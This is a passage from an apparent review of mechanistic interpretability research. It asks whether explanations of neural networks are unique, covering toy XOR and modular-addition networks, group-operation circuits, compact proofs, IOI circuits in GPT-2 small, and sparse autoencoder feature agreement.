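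Both accounts can fit because activations are numbers rather than just on or off. The boundaries in the appendix imply that the first neuron is most active when neither input is on, less active when one is, and least active when both are. A low boundary turns this into "not both" and a high boundary turns it into "neither". Describing the neuron as "more active the fewer inputs are on" avoids the choice, so this part of the disagreement comes from reducing a graded response to two values.

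The 24 interpretations use only six sets of boundaries. Interpretations with the same boundaries give every neuron the same value for every input, and differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never arises. For example, in one version of the first account, layer 2, neuron 2 copies "not both", while in another it computes "not both or neither". These always agree, because "not both" is true whenever "neither" is.

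An experimenter could create the missing combinations by patching, and patch each second-layer neuron to see which one the output depends on. The circuit-first search did neither. It checked that the proposed gates matched the activations on ordinary inputs. This search produced more than 99 percent of the explanations in the first XOR network, so most of the reported explanations were counted without any intervention on the proposed gates.

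The algorithm-first search used interventions and still found 159 assignments. Some of these may differ only in notation. In the appendix's network, four of the 56 formulas fit. Two of them amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which are logically equivalent. The search assigned these two to the same pairs of neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas are related in the same way.

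The variety of circuits is harder to dismiss because the 85 circuits contain different neurons and connections, although a circuit with a harmless extra part counts separately from the same circuit without it. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the choice to one, and they doubt that an otherwise different explanation should be rejected for having one extra neuron. They suggest requiring researchers to account for the parts they leave out as well. The experiment is good evidence that the usual standards do not guarantee a unique explanation, but the number of substantially different explanations is probably far below 45,000.

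### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number n. On a clock face, where n is 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this. They concluded that the network places the numbers around several circles, like the hours on a clock, and adds the angles. The numbers go around each circle at a different frequency.

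On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/n. The identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine give the position of the sum. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right.

The networks showed "grokking", meaning that they first memorised their training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. As part of their evidence, Nanda and colleagues used ablations at every stage of training to measure how well the network did with only the frequencies in their explanation, and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the network suddenly improved on new examples, which suggests that the explanation had identified the mechanism responsible for the improvement.

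Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the clock algorithm and reported that a very similar network uses another one. Their second network had constant attention, so it could only add the two positions together and pass the result to its neurons. The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which ordinary attention makes possible. What they call the pizza algorithm needs only the point halfway between the two positions, which is

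cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Adding 10 and 3 on a clock face gives 1. The two numbers sit at 300 and 90 degrees, measured clockwise from the top. The point halfway between them lies in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have halfway points on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line.

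This method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The halfway points for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ. The pizza algorithm's score for an answer is the clock algorithm's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which falls to zero for opposite numbers. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle left in place and 91.4 percent with three.

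Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. The score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in the constant-attention network, but not in the ordinary one. When they isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. They then trained networks with intermediate kinds of attention and found abrupt switches from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used methods that involved no circles.

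This was evidence against universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, but not against uniqueness, because the two explanations were of different networks. They became competing explanations of the same networks only when other researchers reexamined those said to use the clock.

### Attempts at one account of modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single procedure. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a group of candidates, and only 10 belongs to both groups.

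In these networks, each first-layer neuron's input rises and falls like a wave as the numbers change. Negative inputs become zero, so the neuron is active only for answers near the crest of its wave. These answers roughly form a set of numbers that share a remainder. Neurons of one frequency narrow down the answer, and combining a few frequencies leaves a single candidate. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to make one answer stand out clearly grows only logarithmically with n, and they found the same growth in trained networks. They also replaced the first-layer neurons with exact waves in networks with many different sizes, depths and training settings, and most networks remained as accurate as before.

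Clocks and pizzas have been compared to two programs that follow the same search procedure but store their data differently. On this view, the two explanations are compatible because both fit a more abstract account. The comparison doesn't settle whether the more detailed difference between them is real.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that it is not. They look at the total input each neuron receives before negative values become zero. If a neuron's waves for a and b have the same phase φ, meaning that they peak at the same number, its input is

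cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

The right-hand side depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the halfway point. So in any network whose neurons have matching phases, the neurons receive only the halfway point that the pizza algorithm uses. The phases nearly always matched across hundreds of trained networks, with both ordinary and constant attention. The team also downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock algorithm and found the halfway points there too. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible but does not arise naturally.

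This is strong evidence about what the neurons receive, because it combines a proof with a test on the disputed network itself, but it is weaker evidence about the whole computation. Zhong and colleagues had relied largely on the networks' outputs, which differed greatly between the two kinds of attention, and matching phases alone do not explain that difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that networks of another design give their neurons the separate positions of a and b instead of the halfway point. They count this as the same kind of solution because the halfway point can be calculated from the separate positions. Whether these are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

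Largely the same team wrote both unifying papers, and not all other researchers have adopted their conclusions. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the trigonometric account as the algorithm the networks learnt. McCracken and colleagues themselves cannot explain why networks with neither an extra layer nor trainable number codes use about n/2 frequencies while the rest use far fewer, and they ask whether everyone has missed something.

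### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Addition on a clock face is a group operation, a rule for combining actions that can always be undone. Another is to combine two shuffles of five cards, done one after the other, into the single shuffle that gives the same result. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained on such tasks use a more general version of the clock method. A shuffle, like a turn of a clock hand, can be written as a small table of numbers, or matrix. Multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer whose matrix best fits the product.

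Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They noticed that almost every neuron divides the shuffles into a few sets, called cosets, and responds the same way to every shuffle in a set. For example, one coset contains all the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

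An idealised neuron for this set adds two numbers, one from each shuffle. The first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to one of the five places and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which. The second shuffle moves a card to place 1 from one of the five places and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, again depending on which. The numbers cancel if the two places are the same, which is exactly when the card ends up in place 1. If the places differ, the neuron responds to positive sums, and a partner neuron with the signs reversed responds to negative ones. Both neurons output zero only when the combined shuffle belongs to the set. There are 25 sets of this kind, and knowing which of them contain the combined shuffle is enough to identify the shuffle.

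Stander and colleagues tested this circuit with interventions, but they said it is hard to be confident of any interpretation if two teams can disagree about a network this simple.

### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a stricter test of explanations. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. For the networks that combine shuffles, the proof has four steps:

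1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score exceeds every other score in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3.

If the right answer leads by 5 points and the real scores can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof doesn't cover that input, though the network may well be right. The fraction of inputs that pass is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because it makes the difference in step 3 large, so few inputs pass.

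Gross and colleagues tried this on a simpler task, in which a small transformer has to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the network's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. They wrote 102 versions of the proof that used this explanation to different degrees, and ran them on 151 trained networks.

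Testing all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion calculations and gives the true accuracy, 99.9 percent on average. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, one shorter proof only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about 34 million calculations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent. Proofs that use more of the explanation take about 2 million calculations, but the best of the main versions guarantees only about 70 percent.

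Short proofs give weak guarantees because every part of the network contains some apparently random variation that the explanation does not cover. A proof that does not examine this variation in detail has to allow for the possibility that all of it pushes the network away from the right answer at once, even if the actual errors are small. Gross and colleagues found signs that a more faithful explanation loses less guaranteed accuracy for a given reduction in proof length.

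In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because these proofs measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. However, the method can't rank two explanations when one yields a shorter proof and the other a better guarantee.

### Testing the two accounts of shuffles

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to examine the dispute. They trained 100 networks to combine shuffles of five cards and found that all of them had the properties that both earlier teams had reported. They also found some structure that both teams had missed.

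The structure is easiest to picture with four cards. If each card is assigned to a corner of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces, every shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. These can be written as matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues said. But each neuron's response to a shuffle depends only on where one particular corner goes, so the neuron responds the same way to all shuffles that send that corner to the same place, as Stander and colleagues said. For five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one of the shuffles have both reported properties exactly when they have this structure.

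Each earlier account was therefore correct about individual neurons but incomplete about how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how neurons that only add numbers and remove negative ones could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why training produced those particular weights, since many others would also cancel at the right moments, including some that would make the network perform badly. The new account also explained a puzzle from the earlier work, which was why networks learn one matrix representation far more often than another with the same number of dimensions. Wu and colleagues calculated that the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

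A proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for testing every pair of shuffles. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues' proof from the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. They did not build a proof from the matrix account, which leaves the crucial step unexplained.

For about half of the networks, proofs based on the new account guaranteed nothing either. Closer inspection showed that the weights in many of these networks did not match the explanation, for instance because some necessary neurons were missing. Wu and colleagues regard this as a success for the method, since the failed proofs helped them find networks they did not understand. However, a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. The coset account is partly right even though its proof failed, and a better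 proof might have derived some guarantee from it.

Stander and colleagues' intervention experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their supportive results did little to confirm it. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network for which the account could not be correct, and the results pointed in the same direction.

### Enumeration compared with the published disputes

Enumerating the explanations of one tiny XOR network produced thousands, while research on the shuffle networks reduced two explanations to one. The results differ partly because the two studies set different standards. Méloux and colleagues decided in advance what would count as an explanation and accepted everything that passed. Wu and colleagues looked for structure that neither existing account mentioned, and required more of an explanation than the teams behind those accounts had. Many of the XOR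 interpretations would probably also fail if someone patched the neurons involved.

Compact proofs would not help to choose between the explanations of an XOR network. XOR has only four inputs, and testing all four is quicker than any proof based on an explanation, so no explanation would save any work. Compact proofs become useful only when there are many inputs, and by then the network is usually too large for anyone to list all its explanations. So far, no one has applied both methods to the same network.

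Resolving a dispute between explanations also does not rule out others that nobody has proposed. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each described part of the same structure, so their accounts were compatible and Wu and colleagues could combine them. A monist would expect disagreements to end this way. But Wu and colleagues did not search for a different account that would guarantee the same accuracy with an equally short proof. They showed that their explanation is better than the two earlier ones for about half of the networks. It may be the only explanation that good, but their result does not establish that.

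## Circuits found in pretrained language models

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in an XOR network with 18 connections, but GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 connections between its heads and blocks. In a model that large, researchers look for one circuit that performs a task and then test it. To learn whether other circuits also perform the task, they have to search again with different data, a different method, or a requirement that the new circuit differ from the first.

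### The 2022 circuit and its backups

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by working backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They patched the path from each head to the logits to find the heads that directly affected the answer, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the sentence about Mary and John, "duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and "S-inhibition" heads use this to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two "negative name mover" heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

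When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup heads, only four of which had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues later ablated attention layers in language models recalling facts and found that another layer often compensated (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

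The full circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's score. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, so the 2022 paper already contained two faithful circuits for one task, one inside the other. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger one because it did better on their completeness condition, which requires the circuit and the model to score similarly when the same parts are removed from both. But the larger circuit also failed when they searched for the most revealing parts to remove instead of picking them at random. Its score differed from the damaged model's by up to 3.09 points, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56. GPT-2 small evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

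### Searching for a second circuit

Chen and colleagues set out to find standalone circuits for the same task that overlap as little as possible. They give every edge e in the model an adjustable number lₑ, which a function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Edges with high values stay, and the rest contribute zero. Training adjusts this mask and leaves the model's weights alone. It minimises

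L = L_fidelity + λ_s·L_sparsity + λ_c·L_complete + λ_o·L_overlap

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises large circuits, and the third penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can do the task without it. The λs set the relative importance of the terms. The last term is new:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e of circuits found earlier

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model. Training therefore penalises reusing an edge from an earlier circuit and favours another route if one works equally well.

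This produced two circuits, A and B, that each rank the right name higher in every test sentence. A has 1,158 edges and B has 1,289. They share 96, or 4.1 percent of all the edges that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is roughly double that, though still very small. On eight other sets of test sentences, most of them about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent.

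The penalty only partly explains why the circuits differ, since two runs without it, from different random starting points, overlapped by 18.5 percent on IOI. A and B share 64 percent of their components, so they differ mainly in which connections they keep. The shared components are weak evidence of a common mechanism, because each circuit involves about 70 percent of all components, and random selections of that size would share about 54 percent.

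Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times with the penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6 percent accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. They take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. However, requiring an edge to appear in every run is a severe test, because an edge that independently had a 90 percent chance of appearing in each run would have only a 12 percent chance of appearing in all 20.

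### Whether the circuits work independently

Measurements by Chen and colleagues cast doubt on their claim that these circuits differ from backup heads because several are present and active during normal operation. Removing A from the full model leaves 93 percent of B's edges in place, but accuracy drops to 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing B has almost the same effect. If B were a separate mechanism, the model should still do the task without A, as the toy model with two identical chains does after losing one of them.

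The few shared edges may be vital to both circuits, in which case A and B have a common core. Or B may work only when the rest of the model is inactive, because outside signals interfere with it, in which case the intact model does not rely on B as it stands. Running B alone without the 96 shared edges would help to decide between these possibilities.

Some of the evidence favours a common core. The 11 edges that appeared in all 20 circuits do the task by themselves with more than 90 percent accuracy. Chen and colleagues tried every subset of those 11 and found a circuit of three edges that is right 86.7 percent of the time. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80 percent on the whole task.

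They nevertheless deny that the three edges are essential, partly because removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher. But removing any two cuts accuracy to about 31 percent, so the model needs at least two of the three. Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that removing components one at a time is misleading if they can stand in for one another.

The damaged model ranks the right name above the wrong one only 31 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, which suggests that the removal disrupts the calculation instead of merely withholding information. The three edges also form a single chain, so removing any one of them blocks it. Removing a second must do its damage by some other route, which Chen and colleagues don't identify. A circuit that contains two of these edges would probably pass the test for completeness regardless of what else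 is in it, because removing those two is enough to wreck the model's performance. The fact that A and B both pass is therefore weak evidence that either is a complete account.

Chen and colleagues also divided the sentences by the order of the names and searched each group separately. In both groups, they found accurate circuits that avoid all three edges. This task is much easier, because the answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit can succeed without detecting that a name occurs twice. The result shows that a model can name the first or second person without the three edges, but not that it can choose between them without those edges.

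### Finding a mechanism or building one

Training a mask with more than 32,000 switches might create a new solution to the task instead of revealing the one the model uses. It might select edges that never work together in the intact model but happen to give the right answer when all the others are off. The alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues raised the same concern, because they learnt part of the task themselves.

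The three-edge circuit looks like a case of this. It runs from the input to the first multilayer perceptron block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of any name it attends to. In the intact model, it attends mostly to "Mary", the right answer, and so lowers that name's logit.

The circuit's wiring suggests how such a head could favour "Mary". An attention head uses two of its inputs, the query and the key, to decide where to attend, and a third, the value, to decide what to copy. The three-edge circuit keeps only the value, so the head has nothing to distinguish one position from another and should attend to every word about equally. It would then lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but if it is correct, the circuit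 solves the task by penalising repeated names, using a head that normally has the opposite effect. In that case, GPT-2's weights can complete the sentence this way, but the full model does it differently.

Training masks on a GPT-2 with random weights would be a useful control. High accuracy there would show that the masks themselves account for much of the performance.

How much the circuits differ also depends on the training objective. Chen and colleagues used another mask-training method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. When the circuit only had to give the right answer, the least similar pair of runs had an overlap of 0.064, where 1 means identical. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 0.340. On a task about computer code, the lowest overlaps were 0.109 and 0.344, respectively.

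Chen and colleagues think the second objective only makes the method look stable, because it forces the circuit to keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. That may partly explain the change, but a monist would also predict it, since fewer explanations should meet a stricter standard of faithfulness. Still, the least similar circuits under the stricter objective share only about a third of their combined edges.

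### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose four edges raise the score of the right name by 3, 1, 2 and 2 points. The first two edges together add 4 points, as do the last two, so two circuits that share no edges have the same effect. A large model has so many subsets of edges that such coincidences seem inevitable.

To make this exact, they assume that contributions simply add up and that none exceeds some size B. They record the effect of a subset as a list of D numbers, one for each combination of a test sentence and an output score. For subsets of s edges, each number lies between −sB and sB. If they round every number to the nearest multiple of δ, the number of possible lists is at most

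K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more than K subsets, at least two must have the same rounded list, so their effects differ by no more than δ on every sentence. With enough subsets to spare, two of them must also have few edges in common. The last step is that small differences don't change the model's answer as long as it prefers that answer by a wide enough margin.

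The assumption that contributions add up is doubtful for a model with backup heads, because their contributions depend on which other heads are active. More seriously, the counting step shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. Each circuit would be faithful if its output stayed close to the full model's, but the proof assumes this separately.

The counting condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of sentences grows. The proof treats each head and each multilayer perceptron block as one contribution, so GPT-2 small has 156 contributions and 2¹⁵⁶ subsets of them. Since K is at least 2^D, the argument gives no guarantee for 156 or more sentences, however coarse the rounding. The finer graph used in the experiments has many more edges, so its limit is higher. The theorem describes one way a model could have many faithful circuits, but only experiments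 can show whether real models do.

### Variation with data and method

Methods that do not train a mask also give different circuits on different runs. One such method, ACDC, prunes edges one by one, starting from the output. Chen and colleagues varied only the order in which ACDC processed heads within a layer, which does not affect the model's output. When ACDC replaced removed signals with values from another sentence, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. When it replaced them with zero, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in every run.

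*Edge attribution patching*, a faster method, estimates the effect of every edge from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the method is unstable because an edge's effect varies from sentence to sentence, researchers average it over a limited sample, and a cut-off then keeps one edge and drops another based on small differences between averages. Better estimates would not remove the variation between sentences, which persisted in GPT-2 small even when researchers measured the effects with exact interventions. *Certified Circuits* (2026) similarly warns that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

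Some of this variation is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared the circuits found using four samples of 1,000 sentences, all drawn from the same set of about 10,000. CEAP, a modified form of edge attribution patching, gave more consistent circuits than the standard version, and they were about as faithful. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. A single "IOI circuit" may therefore combine several circuits for different kinds of sentence, which would be compatible explanations of different behaviours.

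In other cases, circuits with different edges seem to perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to produce the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and so did circuits from repeated extractions for equally common words. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also helped with the other groups. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

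Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the tests that had found no difference for word frequency could detect a difference where one existed. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components in six of these models, and the tests detected this difference. The tests compare connections between whole components, so they could miss differences between features inside a component or between positions in the text.

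The team also found that a common way of testing circuits hides how much they differ. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the extra connections performed computations that the selected ones could not.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes the conclusion that different circuits amount to one mechanism. To test whether two competent analysts would tell a regulator the same thing about the same model, Mahale ran circuit searches for IOI in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 returned a circuit. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements differed for 73 percent of pairs of circuits.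 The median pair shared 4 percent of its edges, and a measure of agreement in function was close to chance.

The choice of metric for evaluating circuits affected the statements most. Using a single metric reduced disagreement from 73 to 59 percent, while changing the random sample of sentences made almost no difference. Changing the metric changes the standard an explanation has to meet, so disagreement between metrics is not evidence against uniqueness as defined here. The disagreement that remains under a single metric is more relevant, although those circuits still come from different ablation methods and cut-offs.

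Size explains much of the remaining difference between circuits. About a third of Mahale's circuits have 10 edges, while others have thousands, and a circuit of 10 edges can include at most 1 percent of the edges in a circuit of 1,000. Of the two most common statements, one attributes the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. Mahale says they contradict each other, but the first describes large circuits and the second describes small ones. A small circuit in late layers could be part of a large one that lies mostly in early layers.

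When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only their layers, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed, modestly better than the 38 percent for random sets of edges. This is the fairest of Mahale's figures to compare with the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used one method and chose its cut-off to balance size against faithfulness. Circuits may well be interchangeable under those conditions and still differ in function when researchers vary every setting at once. Each study covers only small models and one or two narrow tasks.

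### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author pilot study, tests all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group, which removes the search method as a source of variation. It examines a common kind of demonstration, in which researchers alter a group of neurons, show that the model's answer changes, and check that altering random neurons has no such effect.

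In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also passed this test when Yavuz reworded the questions or asked new ones. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

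Wang and colleagues substituted averages to avoid this problem with zero ablation. The problem also applies to the standalone circuits of Chen and colleagues, which must work without any constant signals from outside. Some of the circuits' edges may replace those signals rather than help identify names.

The second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is Simba into the two-step question. In most cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the correct one, which never happened with random neurons. All 12 were rarely needed. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

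Often, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Among the questions on which the full group succeeded, such pairs existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. They were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer originally led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the 4-point cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation on new questions.

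Whether separate sets of neurons can each overturn the right answer should depend on the size of its lead. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce that lead by 1 point. Any four could then overturn a lead of 3.5 points, and the 12 can be divided into three separate sets of four. A lead of 6.5 points would take seven neurons to overturn, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The measured effects were close to additive in this way, though the neurons varied in strength and their combined effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

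One list of how far each neuron shifts the answer, together with the size of the lead, predicts fairly well which subsets will succeed. A monist can therefore accept that many subsets are sufficient without accepting that there are many explanations. The list covers only the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, and only their effect at the last position in the text.

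## Feature dictionaries: whether they agree and how much they leave out

Heads, blocks and neurons come with the network, so researchers who disagree about a circuit still agree on the parts it could contain. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features, which many researchers hoped would be the network's real units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it contains every feature needed) and atomic (its units don't divide into smaller ones).

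### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations at one place in a model. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, these are a list x of 768 numbers for each token. The encoder converts x into a list f of feature activations, most of them zero. Each feature i also has a direction dᵢ, which is another list of 768 numbers. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activation:

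x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to minimise the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, a sum of squared differences. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code. People or language models then interpret each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.

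The designer has to choose the size of the dictionary, the sparsity and the architecture. Leask and colleagues used dictionaries for GPT-2 small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. In all of them, between 35 and 44 features were active on an average token. In the older ReLU architecture, the sparsity penalty S(f) is the sum of the feature activations, which also shrinks activations that should be large. TopK autoencoders drop this penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each token. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and set any activation below it to zero.

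### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Training starts from random numbers generated from a value called the seed. If a dictionary consisted of the network's real units, the seed shouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity within pairs.

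They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and its decoder both matched it to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would usually produce. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

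Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features, trained on one block of Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30 percent. Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

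Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to one or a few characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only that dictionary might never learn that the first feature exists.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. They attribute the disagreement to local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve. A monist could reply that only the dictionary with the lowest loss counts, and that there may be just one. But nobody can check every local optimum for a real model, and sparsity alone doesn't rule out ties, as the rotated code showed. Which dictionary has the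 lowest loss would also depend on λ and the dictionary size, which the designer chooses.

### Training choices that raise agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think much of the disagreement is avoidable. They rely on a theorem about data in which every point is an exact sum of at most k features. If different sparse codes always produce different data points, and the data include a suitable set of examples, only one dictionary can reconstruct the data perfectly, apart from the order and scale of its features. A TopK autoencoder comes closer to these conditions than a ReLU one because it enforces the limit of k. On artificial data made from 16 features in 8 dimensions, the features learned by TopK autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for ReLU autoencoders.

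Language models don't meet the conditions, because reconstruction is never perfect and nobody knows the true k. The theorem also requires an enormous number of examples, k·C(d, k)², where d is the number of features in the dictionary and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For the artificial data, with three features active at a time, that is 940,800. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, it is more than 10¹⁶ even if only two are active at once. Fewer examples can be enough in practice, as in the artificial test, which used 50,000, but then the theorem gives no guarantee.

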